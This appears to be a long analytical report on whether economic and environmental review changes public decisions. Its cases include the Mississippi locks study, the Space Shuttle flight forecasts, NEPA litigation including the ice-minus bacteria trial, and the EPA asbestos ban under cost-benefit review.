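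Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist in St Louis, led the economic work. The Corps's older model assumed that shippers would keep sending the same amount of grain by barge until barges cost as much as the alternative, and would then switch all at once. Sweeney's team built a model in which shippers switched gradually, to railways or to nearer buyers, as barge costs rose. This reduced the estimated value of longer locks, because a farmer with a good alternative loses less from delays on the river. By 1998 the team had calculated that the locks would cost more than they were worth. The Corps then removed Sweeney as team leader.

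His successors used a lower figure for how readily shippers would leave the river, and the result turned positive. In February 2000 Sweeney gave a sworn statement and internal messages to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures. *The Washington Post* reported on them the same month. One memo told staff they would have to find some other way to capture the need for the improvements if the demand curves and traffic forecasts did not.

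The Special Counsel found Sweeney's allegations credible enough to require an investigation. In late 2000 the Army's inspector general concluded that senior officers had manipulated the analysis and that the Corps had an institutional bias towards large construction projects. The inspector general's report is much stronger evidence of intent than a pattern of overruns, though it concerns one study.

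The National Academies' research council reviewed the economics in 2001. Its committee considered Sweeney's kind of model an advance in principle but thought the data too thin to support his results. It also criticised the Corps's forecasts of grain traffic and advised the Corps to look first at cheaper measures, such as scheduling tows or charging for use of the locks at busy times.

The Corps restarted the study and in 2004 recommended seven new 1,200-foot locks and an ecological restoration programme. This time it used several traffic scenarios, and the locks' benefits exceeded their costs in only some of them. A second review by the research council again found the traffic forecasts unconvincing, because grain exports had been flat for about two decades. Congress authorised the locks anyway in 2007, overriding President Bush's veto of the bill. In 2022 the Corps allocated the first large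 sum for construction, $732 million for a single lock.

Sweeney's disclosures delayed the locks by years but did not stop them, because Congress could authorise a project whatever the analysis showed. The disclosures had a more lasting effect on procedure, as the 2007 law also made independent review compulsory for most Corps projects costing more than $45 million.

### The Space Shuttle's flight rate

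An outside analyst offers little protection against bias if the sponsor supplies the main forecast. Around 1970 NASA wanted a reusable spacecraft to follow the Apollo moon programme, and the White House budget office demanded an economic justification, including an independent study. NASA hired Mathematica, a Princeton consultancy, where the economists Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern led the work.

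Mathematica compared the cost of flying a future space programme on the Shuttle and on single-use rockets. The Shuttle would be expensive to develop but would save money on each mission, partly because astronauts could retrieve and repair satellites, which could then be built more cheaply. The result therefore depended on the number of flights. Suppose development costs $6 billion today, each flight saves $30 million, and the savings run for twelve years starting in year eight. Without discounting, the Shuttle breaks even at about 17 flights a year. At Mathematica's 10 percent discount rate, it needs about 57.

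Mathematica's reports of May 1971 and January 1972 relied on mission plans of roughly 500 to more than 700 flights over twelve or thirteen years, or about 40 to 60 a year. The plans came largely from NASA and the Defense Department. Mathematica defended this level of activity as similar to the average of the previous eight years, but American launches had been falling since the mid-1960s. The case was also somewhat circular, since a low cost per launch depended on frequent launches, which in turn depended on a low cost.

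The need for so many flights affected the design. NASA had to capture nearly all American launches, including military ones, so it needed the Air Force's support. The Air Force wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long and 15 feet wide, and a craft that could glide about 1,100 nautical miles to either side of its path before landing. Gliding that far required large delta wings and a heavier heat shield.

In 1971 the budget office told NASA to expect no growth in its budget. That left about $5 billion for development, roughly half the cost of a fully reusable craft, so NASA turned to a design that used solid-fuel boosters and threw away its large fuel tank on every flight. This design was cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly. Heiss and Morgenstern recommended a design of this type in October 1971, before the final decision.

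President Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972, over the doubts of budget officials who had argued for a smaller vehicle. His reasons included protecting aerospace jobs before an election and keeping Americans in space. The economic case probably influenced the vehicle's design more than the decision to approve it.

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, averaging fewer than five flights a year and never exceeding nine. NASA had planned to prepare each craft for its next flight in about two weeks, but the work took months. The flight forecast was wrong by a factor of about ten, although the error alone doesn't show whether NASA's planners believed the forecast.

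### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting replaces part of the sponsor's judgement with the record of finished projects. An analyst collects comparable projects and works out how far each one's final cost exceeded the estimate made at the same stage. Suppose ten railways had overruns of −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 55, 80 and 120 percent. The average is 35.5 percent, so if engineers estimate that a new railway will cost $1 billion, its expected cost is about $1.36 billion. A government that will accept only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding its budget adds 80 percent and sets aside $1.8 billion.

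According to Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021), the UK made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. HM Treasury still requires analysts to raise estimated costs and durations and lower estimated benefits, using their own organisation's past errors where it has records. Organisations without records can use standard percentages (uplifts). Analysts reduce the uplift as they identify a project's specific risks and pay to prevent them. This is sensible if the risks have really gone, but it also lets a sponsor argue for moving the estimate back towards the original figure.

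Eliasson cites Park's study as evidence that the British method reduced overruns. But a bigger budget reduces overruns even if the project costs as much as before. An equal uplift for all railways also leaves their ranking unchanged, so an agency with a fixed budget would choose the same ones. The uplift has more effect under a substantive test, where it can push a project's ratio below the required level. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that raising that level to compensate for bias increases the average disappointment among approved projects, because projects then need larger chance errors in their favor to pass.

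### Outside review

Norway introduced outside review in 2000 and expanded it in 2006. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, describes the procedure for projects above 750 million kroner, or about €75 million. The responsible agency first studies the problem and several possible solutions, with a cost-benefit analysis of each. Consultants hired by the Ministry of Finance check that study and do their own analysis of costs, benefits and uncertainty. The government then rejects the project or lets planning continue.

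Before parliament approves the funding, consultants review the project again. They estimate a range of possible costs and the probability of each, then recommend a budget and a reserve. The reviewers answer to a ministry that has to find the money and has little reason to want the project, unlike Mathematica, which was under contract to NASA.

Of the first 67 projects to go through this final review, 80 percent finished within budget. The gap between the agencies' estimates and the consultants' also narrowed over time, which suggests that the agencies began to expect scrutiny. But part of the success, according to the comparison, came from larger budgets. Costs still rose substantially in the years before the formal decision, and the 20 projects that researchers evaluated after completion did worst on benefits relative to costs. Outside review has made Norway's budgets more reliable, but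 there is much less evidence that it has led the country to choose better projects.

As a remedy, Eliasson proposes investigating more projects than the budget can cover and cancelling the weaker ones once their costs are clearer. He also wants a published list of the projects just outside the plan, so everyone can see what a cost increase would displace. No country in these studies has tested the full proposal.

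### Checks after completion

Comparing forecasts with results provides the data that the other remedies need, and it could make forecasters more careful if their reputations depended on their accuracy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed professional or even criminal penalties for consistent and foreseeable errors. Yet Norway does not require projects to be checked after completion, although a university programme evaluates selected ones. In Britain, only 34 percent of the government's major projects had good plans for evaluation, according to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*. The projects without good plans had a total cost of £456 billion.

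Britain's Treasury now tells officials not to require a minimum benefit-cost ratio, which weakens the incentive to inflate the figure. The Treasury sets no minimum itself, but local authorities and others complained during its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) that some funders would only support projects with a ratio above a set level, such as 1 or 2. Sponsors then treated that level as a target and put their effort into finding more benefits to price.

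The review was mainly about whether appraisal treated poorer regions fairly, and it kept the rules on optimism. Its most useful change for forecasting may be the promise to publish the business cases for major projects. HM Treasury reported in June 2026 that this was now happening consistently. Outsiders will be able to compare the forecasts with what the projects cost and deliver, though for most projects that will take years.

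## Does environmental review stop or reshape projects?

US agencies appear to rarely refuse projects because of a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), though they publish no overall count. There is more evidence that reviews change and delay projects. The length of the delay has depended largely on what judges do when they find a review faulty, and in December 2026 Congress took away most of their power to decide that.

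### From proposal to decision

NEPA applies to "major federal actions", which include many private projects that need a federal permit. Officials first check whether a proposal belongs to a category their agency already considers harmless, such as routine trail repairs. If it does, this "categorical exclusion" ends the review. If officials don't know whether the effects would be significant, they write a short environmental assessment to find out (*Sierra Club v. Marsh*, 1st Cir. 1985). A finding of no significant impact also ends the review.

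Any other proposal needs a full environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. The statement must cover the project's effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible use of resources. Officials then publish their decision and the reasons for it. The duty is procedural, so a statement that predicts serious harm doesn't oblige them to reject the proposal.

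In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported an official estimate that about 95 percent of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1 percent were full environmental impact statements. Sponsors have a reason to redesign early, because a project whose effects fall below "significant" avoids the full statement, the longest stage of review.

### What the courts enforced

Congress wrote a short law and left judges to decide how strictly to apply it. The judges began with nuclear power. According to Resources (1971), the Atomic Energy Commission had until recently examined only the radiation from the plants it licensed. It then adopted rules under which environmental data accompanied each application, but licensing hearing boards did not have to consider the data unless someone raised an objection.

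In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that courts could make agencies follow the procedures in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). According to LSU's *Major NEPA Cases*, the commission had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs. It could not rely on another agency's certificate that the plant met pollution standards. Opponents of a project could now sue over a skipped step without showing that the project itself was a mistake. The Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland still opened, in 1975.

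The *Calvert Cliffs* judges had also suggested that a court might overturn a decision that plainly gave the environment too little weight. The Supreme Court ruled this out in later cases, and explained why most fully in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort at Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. Its environmental impact statement ran to almost 150 pages and compared five levels of development, from none to a resort for 10,500 skiers. The service chose the second-largest option, for 8,200 skiers.

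The state's game department warned that the proposed ski resort could shrink the local herd of about 30,000 mule deer by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a 15 percent loss. An appeals court ruled that the service needed a finished plan for reducing the harm and, if it lacked good information, an analysis of the worst case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the service had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not have to adopt any. The justices wrote that the service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, because NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Courts could still reject an impact statement that left out a serious effect or a reasonable discussion of remedies. Despite the ruling, nobody ever built the resort.

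*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) narrowed what an environmental impact statement has to cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that an appeals court had cancelled the railway's approval partly because the federal rail board had not analysed the extra drilling and refining that the line would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, holding that agencies do not have to analyse separate projects outside their authority and that judges must give agencies substantial deference in deciding how much a review should cover. The board's review could therefore leave out the effects of producing and refining the oil.

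Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway because of harm caused by its cargo. Courts can still check whether an agency took a "hard look" at a project's own effects, including pollution that travels far downstream. But as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out, a fault in the statement no longer necessarily means the court should cancel the approval.

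### How long reviews take and how often opponents sue

Most reviews are quick. Fleischman and colleagues (2020) analysed 33,976 Forest Service decisions from 2005 to 2018 and found a median review time of 131 days. Only 1.9 percent involved a full environmental impact statement. The service was starting fewer than half as many projects a year as it had before 2010. Review may have deterred some of them, but fighting wildfires also took a growing share of the service's money and staff over those years.

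Full statements take much longer. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 that led to decisions between 2010 and 2018. The average time from the first public notice to the decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5. A quarter took more than six years. Sponsors also use this time to raise money, revise designs and apply for other permits, so the Act does not cause all of the delay.

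Lawsuits over NEPA decisions are rare overall but common for large projects. Ruple and Race reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied 355 large energy and transport projects with full environmental impact statements and found that opponents sued over 28 percent of them, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and half of the pipelines.

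The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the approval or review and the end of the appeal. An opponent who loses in court may therefore still delay a project for years, particularly if lenders won't finance construction while the case is pending.

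### Do reviews improve projects?

Researchers have found changes in design harder to measure. Ruple and Capone (2016) compared oil and gas proposals in the Mountain West with the versions that federal agencies approved after review, and found that the approved versions had smaller predicted impacts. Part of the reduction may not be real, because a company that expects to bargain can ask for more wells than it needs. The agency might also have demanded the same changes under other laws.

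European governments have required similar assessments since a 1985 directive, which also left officials free to approve harmful projects. Wood and Jones (1997) studied 40 British planning decisions and found that assessment had only a modest influence on most of them. Cashmore and colleagues (2004) reviewed research from several countries and concluded that assessment played a limited role in both the approval and the design of projects. They attributed this mainly to developers and officials treating assessment as separate from the decision.

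Environmental review changes some projects before the formal assessment begins. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005) studied how Danish authorities decide which projects need an assessment and found that developers changed some projects during discussions at this stage. A study that starts with the published impact statement would miss these changes.

The forecasts in the statements are often too vague to check. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 American statements with what happened. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than 30 percent were close to the outcome without some qualification. Bisset (1984) reported on four British developments whose assessments contained 791 predictions. Auditors could test only 77 of them and judged 57 of those probably accurate. The predictions they could not test may have been less accurate. Neither study gives officials much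 reason to rely on a statement to predict how bad a project will be.

### The ice-minus bacteria

In the 1980s, a lawsuit under the Act delayed one of the first planned releases of a genetically engineered organism. The bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* lives on many plants and makes frost damage worse because it carries a protein that helps ice form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. They wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" strain on a small plot of potatoes, where it would compete with the ordinary bacteria.

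The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw publicly funded genetic engineering, approved the trial in June 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued that September. In May 1984, shortly before the researchers planned to start, a judge stopped the trial and barred NIH from approving any other release.

The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), in an opinion by Judge Wright, who had also written *Calvert Cliffs*. NIH had prepared no environmental assessment, and its scientific review had barely discussed whether the bacteria might spread beyond the plot. The court kept the field trial on hold until NIH completed an adequate assessment, but it lifted the ban on approving other releases. NIH would need a full impact statement only if the assessment pointed to significant effects. The judges did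 not find that the bacteria were dangerous. Judge George MacKinnon complained in a separate opinion that opponents of scientific progress were using delay as a tactic.

The Berkeley field trial began in late April 1987, almost four years after NIH approved it. The lawsuit caused only part of the delay. The Environmental Protection Agency had begun regulating such bacteria as pesticides, and a challenge in a California court delayed a field trial planned for the summer of 1986. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company with a similar strain, temporarily lost its permit after injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. It sprayed strawberries a few days before the Berkeley team treated its potatoes. Vandals pulled up plants at both sites.

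The treated potatoes suffered less frost damage, and the researchers found that the engineered bacteria spread little beyond the plot. No company sold the engineered strain. Growers could buy a product made from a naturally occurring bacterium, which faced fewer regulatory obstacles.

The court was right that NIH had hardly considered spread, the obvious risk of releasing a living organism. But an assessment of one potato plot should take months, and the trial was delayed for years. The extra study mostly gave regulators better grounds for a decision NIH had already made, and it didn't lead to a safer organism.

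### Delay as a constraint

Critics of how courts have applied the Act see the ice-minus case as typical. Schiff and Yates, who welcomed the *Seven County* ruling, argue that lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a powerful means of obstructing large projects. Driggs, Thomas and Granier, lawyers who have represented the mining industry or its projects, cite the Kensington gold mine in Alaska, where they say NEPA reviews and lawsuits delayed production by 17 years. The example is weaker than it sounds because the Kensington case that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was about a Clean Water Act permit.

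Delay is a poor way to screen out harmful projects because its cost to a sponsor depends on the project's finances, not on the harm the project would do to others. Suppose three mines are each delayed by 4.5 years, and each owner discounts future profits at 7 percent a year. The delay reduces each mine's present value by about 26 percent. Suppose each owner must also spend $80 million, in today's money, on lawyers, land and staff during the delay.

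| Mine | Value to owner if it starts now | Value after the wait and its costs | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | −$6m | $10m |
| B | $100m | −$6m | $200m |
| C | $150m | +$31m | $200m |

The owners of A and B give up and the owner of C carries on. The delay stops one harmful mine, but it also stops the only one worth building and lets another harmful one through.

Real delays are a little less indiscriminate than this, because opponents choose which projects to challenge and presumably prefer those they consider most harmful. But they also sue over projects that are unpopular with neighbours or affect one rare species, which helps explain why solar farms face so many lawsuits.

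Defenders reply that the threat of a long review improves projects before anyone files an application. Representative Jared Huffman of California, quoted in AP's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025), called reviews "a tool to prevent costly, harmful mistakes". The Danish evidence partly supports this, but researchers have measured delay much better than early improvement. The two may also be connected. A developer who expects four years in court has a good reason to move a road away from a wetland, but may not bother if a lawsuit can no longer delay construction.

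### The rules since 2025

Recent changes in American law are about to test that possibility. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the rules that had guided all agencies' reviews for nearly 50 years and told agencies to write their own, narrower rules. According to Kranz and Perls, the Interior Department introduced a procedure for some energy projects that gives staff 28 days to finish a full environmental impact statement.

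President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. Under the act, a court that finds a NEPA violation must send the review back to the agency, which has up to 180 days to correct it. Work continues in the meantime, because judges may not cancel or suspend an approval over such a violation, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). Only people who commented on the review and allege direct harm may sue, and Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that they have 150 days to do so, down from six years.

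The law also reduces the number of reviews. Most federal loans and loan guarantees no longer require one, according to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. Agencies must complete an assessment within a year and a full statement within two, and can take longer only with the sponsor's consent. They have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

Opponents of the law think it makes the duty unenforceable. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful court remedies the Act will be "virtually impossible to enforce", especially against officials acting in bad faith. Other laws can still stop a project, and a public statement can still embarrass an agency or alert a state government. If these rules had applied in 1985, however, the court could have ordered NIH to write the missing assessment but could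 not have kept the ice-minus bacteria in the laboratory until it was done. An assessment is of little use if it comes after a release that nobody can reverse.

A corrected review may also come too late to stop an ordinary project. According to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*, once a private project has all its federal permits, an agency generally cannot withdraw them on environmental grounds unless new information shows a need to prevent urgent and substantial harm. An agency that finds a serious but not urgent problem while correcting its review may therefore have to let the project continue.

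## Has economic review changed what regulators decide?

Under economic review, a US agency that wants to restrict a hazard must first estimate what the restriction would cost and what harm it would prevent. The review therefore examines the safeguard, whereas an environmental review examines the project that might do harm. Since 1981, economic review has changed the details of many rules, most often by making them cheaper, but researchers have found little statistical evidence that it changes which rules agencies adopt. The clearest exception is chemicals, where losing the asbestos case deterred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from further bans for 25 years.

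### From draft to court

Congress first passes a law that orders or allows an agency to act. The agency's staff then draft a rule. If they expect it to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, they also prepare a regulatory impact analysis. They send both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the small office in the President's budget agency that reviews regulations. OIRA can accept the draft, negotiate changes or return it. The agency then publishes its proposal, considers public comments and sends the final version to OIRA for review.

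In 2006 OIRA reviewed 600 rules in an average of 56 days each, accepting 69 percent with changes and 27 percent without, according to Hahn and Tetlock's *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008). A change might be a corrected sentence or a much weaker pollution limit, so it is hard to judge OIRA's influence from these figures. They also leave out provisions that agencies never submit. Driesen reports in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (2006) that transport officials told congressional auditors in 1996 that they did not propose some provisions because they knew OIRA would reject them.

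Opponents can challenge the final rule in court, where judges normally ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. Executive Order 12866 creates no right to sue over a poor analysis, but judges may examine the analysis if a law requires the agency to consider costs or if the agency used the analysis to justify the rule. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court's majority and dissenters agreed that agencies should normally consider costs when the law allows it.

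### Have the analyses changed the rules?

Hahn and Tetlock concluded that analysis had probably mattered in particular cases but found no compelling evidence of a large overall effect. The most direct test they describe is Farrow's (2000) study of 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. If reviewers were screening out rules that were poor value, the rejected rules should have cost far more per life saved than the adopted ones, but they cost only slightly more. The cost per life saved also did not fall between proposal and final rule, or over the years.

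An analysis showing that a rule's costs exceed its benefits does not reliably stop the rule either. Hahn and Tetlock used official estimates for 95 major rules issued from 1995 to 2005 and found that 14 probably cost more than they were worth, by a combined $2.8 billion a year. The other 81 are weaker evidence that review works than they seem, because the agencies that wanted the rules wrote the analyses, and the sample leaves out rules whose benefits the agencies didn't estimate in dollars.

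The effect may be small partly because many analyses contain too little to act on. Hahn and Dudley scored 74 environmental analyses from three administrations against a list of 76 items. They found that 69 percent gave no figure for net benefits. Analyses written before the end of 1990 included an average of 30.0 items, and later ones included 30.5. In two cases, EPA had estimated how many lives a rule would save but had not taken the last step of multiplying that number by the value of a statistical life.

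Case studies give a more favourable picture. In 1997 Richard Morgenstern, a former EPA economist, edited a book on twelve environmental rules. The contributors, mostly people who had worked on the rules, reported that economic analysis had reduced costs in all twelve cases and increased benefits in five. As economists, they had some interest in finding that economics had helped, and the twelve rules were not a random sample. They also said that analysis helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but seldom led an agency to consider a completely different solution.

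Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) found a stronger connection between estimated costs and benefits and regulators' decisions. In *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* they examined EPA's choices about individual pesticide uses and asbestos products, where the law required the agency to weigh costs and benefits. EPA was more likely to ban a use if the ban would prevent more cancers, and less likely if it would cost more. However, its choices implied that it would accept costs of more than $40 million to prevent one case of cancer, far above the values economists were using. In related work on 19 pesticides, Cropper and colleagues found that EPA's decisions also varied with whether growers or environmental groups had lobbied the agency.

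This result resembles the one for Swedish road planners. Analysis predicted decisions best when officials were choosing among many similar options and had accepted weighing costs against benefits as part of their job. The rules Farrow studied came from several agencies working under different laws, some of which gave costs little or no weight.

Economists at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, later scored analyses for completeness on a scale from 0 to 20. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) used the scores for 126 major rules proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later adopted. The average score was 10.7, and courts overturned at least part of 23 of the rules. Rules with better analysis were less likely to be overturned, but only if the agency had explained how it used the analysis.

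Claiming to have relied on a poor analysis seemed to make defeat in court more likely, so an agency with one had a reason to say nothing about it. The finding rests on only 23 defeats, and agencies that explain themselves may differ in other ways from those that don't. It does fit the interviews with 25 senior officials that Ellig published in 2019. Most thought a good analysis helped an agency win a lawsuit but did little to prevent one.

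### The asbestos ban

Asbestos resists fire and corrosion, and manufacturers once put it in products from brakes to water pipes. Its dust causes lung cancer, a scarring disease called asbestosis, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1979 EPA chose asbestos as a test case for the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The act allowed the agency to restrict chemicals already on sale if they posed an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that would adequately protect against that risk.

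EPA's 1989 asbestos ban would have ended almost all uses in three stages by 1997. The agency estimated that over 13 years the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. For the ban as a whole, that is $3 million to $5.4 million per discounted life. But nearly three-quarters of the lives saved came from banning asbestos in brakes and similar products, and banning some other products would have cost much more per life saved.

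| Product | Cost of ban | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128m–$227m | 3 | $43m–$76m |
| Shingles | $23m–$34m | 0.32 | $72m–$106m |
| Coatings | $46m–$181m | 3.33 | $14m–$54m |
| Paper products | $4m–$5m | 0.60 | $7m–$8m |

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit ruled against the agency on almost every product. The act required "substantial evidence" for a rule, a stricter standard than the usual one. The judges objected mainly that EPA had compared only a total ban with no further action. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or tighter workplace controls would save, so nobody could tell whether a ban was the least burdensome adequate choice.

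The judges also faulted EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes, writing that "a death is a death", whatever material caused it. According to a study EPA had commissioned, replacement brakes without asbestos might perform badly in cars designed for asbestos ones. The likely substitutes for asbestos pipe were iron and PVC, and EPA acknowledged that making either might cause about as many cancers.

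EPA had counted deaths only up to the year 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. It then cited the later deaths as a reason to accept the high costs. The judges said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not be a "trump card" against any cost. They pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work in the year of the ruling would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA's calculation ended. The agency had also relied on exposure estimates that it disclosed only after the public hearings.

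The court sent the rule back for EPA to reconsider, without finding that asbestos was safe or ruling out a future ban. It said it would have been tempted to uphold the ban on asbestos in brakes if cost and exposure had been the only issues. But EPA never reissued the rule, and the ban survived only for uses that had already ended. Agency officials later told congressional auditors that after this decision they would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans on other chemicals.

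Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) uses internal EPA records to attribute much of the ten-year delay to the White House budget office, which blocked the asbestos ban after lobbying by the industry and pressed EPA to leave the problem to the workplace safety agency. This disputes the usual explanation, that cost-benefit analysis made the law unworkable because an EPA that couldn't ban asbestos couldn't ban anything. Against the advice of many of the agency's own experts, EPA officials then left risks to the general public out of their analysis, excluded some known diseases and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. They also refused to put a monetary value on the lives they did count. Rothschild concludes that a fuller analysis would have shown benefits greater than costs.

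That is plausible for the ban as a whole, given its modest average cost per life saved, but harder to show for pipe or shingles, where EPA would have had to find many times more deaths. Driesen adds that the agency lacked the data to quantify asbestosis fully. Even a complete count of deaths would not have provided the missing comparison with labels and workplace controls. The requirement could stop later bans without being impossible to meet, if officials believed that another attempt would take ten years and might fail.

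The effect on asbestos was smaller than on other chemicals, because lawsuits by injured workers bankrupted much of the industry anyway. Most hazardous chemicals don't cause a disease that doctors can trace so easily to one substance, so their makers faced less pressure from lawsuits.

### The 2016 law

When Congress amended the act in 2016, Democrats' main demand was that regulators first decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs. Congress agreed, and also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and the trial-like hearings that had slowed the asbestos rule. In return, the chemical industry won limits on state law. States had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards by then, and under the amended act they generally can't restrict a chemical once a federal finding says it poses no unreasonable risk.

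Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain, because analysts can bias a risk assessment as easily as a cost-benefit analysis. The first Trump administration undercounted illnesses and left out exposures that other laws covered, which helped it find that some uses of toxic chemicals posed no unreasonable risk. Such findings could also block state action.

The new law has nevertheless produced bans. In EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), the agency acted against the only type of asbestos still imported, 35 years after its first attempt. In the same year it banned most uses of two industrial solvents, methylene chloride and trichloroethylene. An administration that favoured regulation issued these rules, so the change in the law doesn't fully explain them. But earlier such administrations had issued no comparable bans under the old act.

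### Does review favour weaker rules?

Driesen argues that the asbestos case is typical and that cost-benefit analysis nearly always weakens protection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, argues that it can also show when a rule is too weak. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore take a similar view in *Retaking Rationality* (2008). They accept that opponents of regulation have often misused the method but blame environmental groups for leaving it to those opponents. They want environmental groups to fight for better analysis, for example by insisting that analysts count a rule's side benefits as carefully as its side costs.

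The best example for those who say review changes decisions is lead in petrol. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to relax the limits on lead. EPA economists then estimated that tighter limits would cost less than $2 billion over four years. They put the benefits at about $3 billion in savings on vehicle maintenance, nearly $2 billion from treating and teaching fewer lead-poisoned children, and more than $18 billion from lower blood pressure in adults. They also found that letting refiners save up credits for early reductions would cut costs by another $200 million. The administration adopted much stricter limits than it had inherited, and Christopher DeMuth, who headed OIRA at the time, recalled that the analysis had persuaded everyone.

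Driesen accepts the example but points to what came before it. EPA ordered the first large reduction of lead in petrol in the 1970s, when it suspected that the lead was harming people but could not prove it or estimate how many. A court upheld the order five to four, holding that the law allowed precaution. Blood lead levels then fell along with lead in petrol, which let researchers measure the connection. If EPA had needed a favourable cost-benefit result for the first reduction, it might never have obtained the data that justified the second.

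Driesen finds that cost-benefit analysis did not clearly make the rule stricter in any of Morgenstern's other four cases of increased benefits. For a rule on cleaner petrol, EPA never put a monetary value on the benefits. For a rule on water pollution from chemical plants, the claimed gain was a non-binding recommendation that companies also reduce air pollution. The owners of a power station near the Grand Canyon agreed to cut its pollution by 90 percent because a cost study showed that averaging emissions over a year made a cut of that size cheaper than a smaller one. The case of lead in drinking water is less clear. The favourable analysis may have helped, but EPA justified the rule on technical grounds.

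Congressional auditors studied 85 health, safety and environmental rules and said OIRA had significantly changed 25 of them between June 2001 and July 2002. Driesen also examined those 25 rules. OIRA had pushed for weaker protection in 24 cases, and the remaining case had no clear effect on safety.

This is strong evidence about how OIRA's reviewers behaved but weaker evidence about cost-benefit analysis itself. In 19 of the 25 cases, the agency had not put a dollar value on the benefits, so OIRA had no complete cost-benefit result to apply. In the other six, the agency had found that benefits exceeded costs, but OIRA still asked for weaker rules, and in three of those it didn't seem to dispute the finding. For snowmobiles, EPA had proposed to halve emissions and calculated that fuel savings alone would be more than twice the cost. After OIRA objected that some models might leave the market,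 EPA settled for a 30 percent cut in carbon monoxide, and a court later found EPA's reasoning arbitrary. Revesz and Livermore could fairly say that a reviewer who followed the cost-benefit analysis would have accepted the original proposal.

The sample covers 13 months under one president, and OIRA has sometimes supported strict rules. It worked with EPA on the 2004 limits for diesel engines in construction and farm machinery, which had estimated benefits of $80 billion a year and costs of $2 billion. In 2001 it also urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule, proposed two years earlier, requiring food labels to list trans fats.

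Courts have been more even-handed. Bull and Ellig (2017) reviewed major federal appeals in which someone challenged an agency's economic analysis. Among the decisions that struck down part of a rule, 44 percent suggested that the agency had regulated too much and 56 percent that it had regulated too little. In one, judges faulted fuel economy standards for light trucks partly because officials had put no value on reducing carbon emissions.

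Even when analysts do honest work, however, the procedure itself is tilted against regulation. An agency can usually get cost estimates from the companies that will pay, while the benefits may depend on diseases that nobody has measured. OIRA can return a rule that costs too much, but it has no comparable power to make an agency write a rule that would do more good than harm. It has also spent less effort reviewing proposals to remove protections. In the early 1980s it argued at length over the analysis EPA would need to tighten one air quality standard, but cleared the repeal of another in two days.

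### Limits on cost alone

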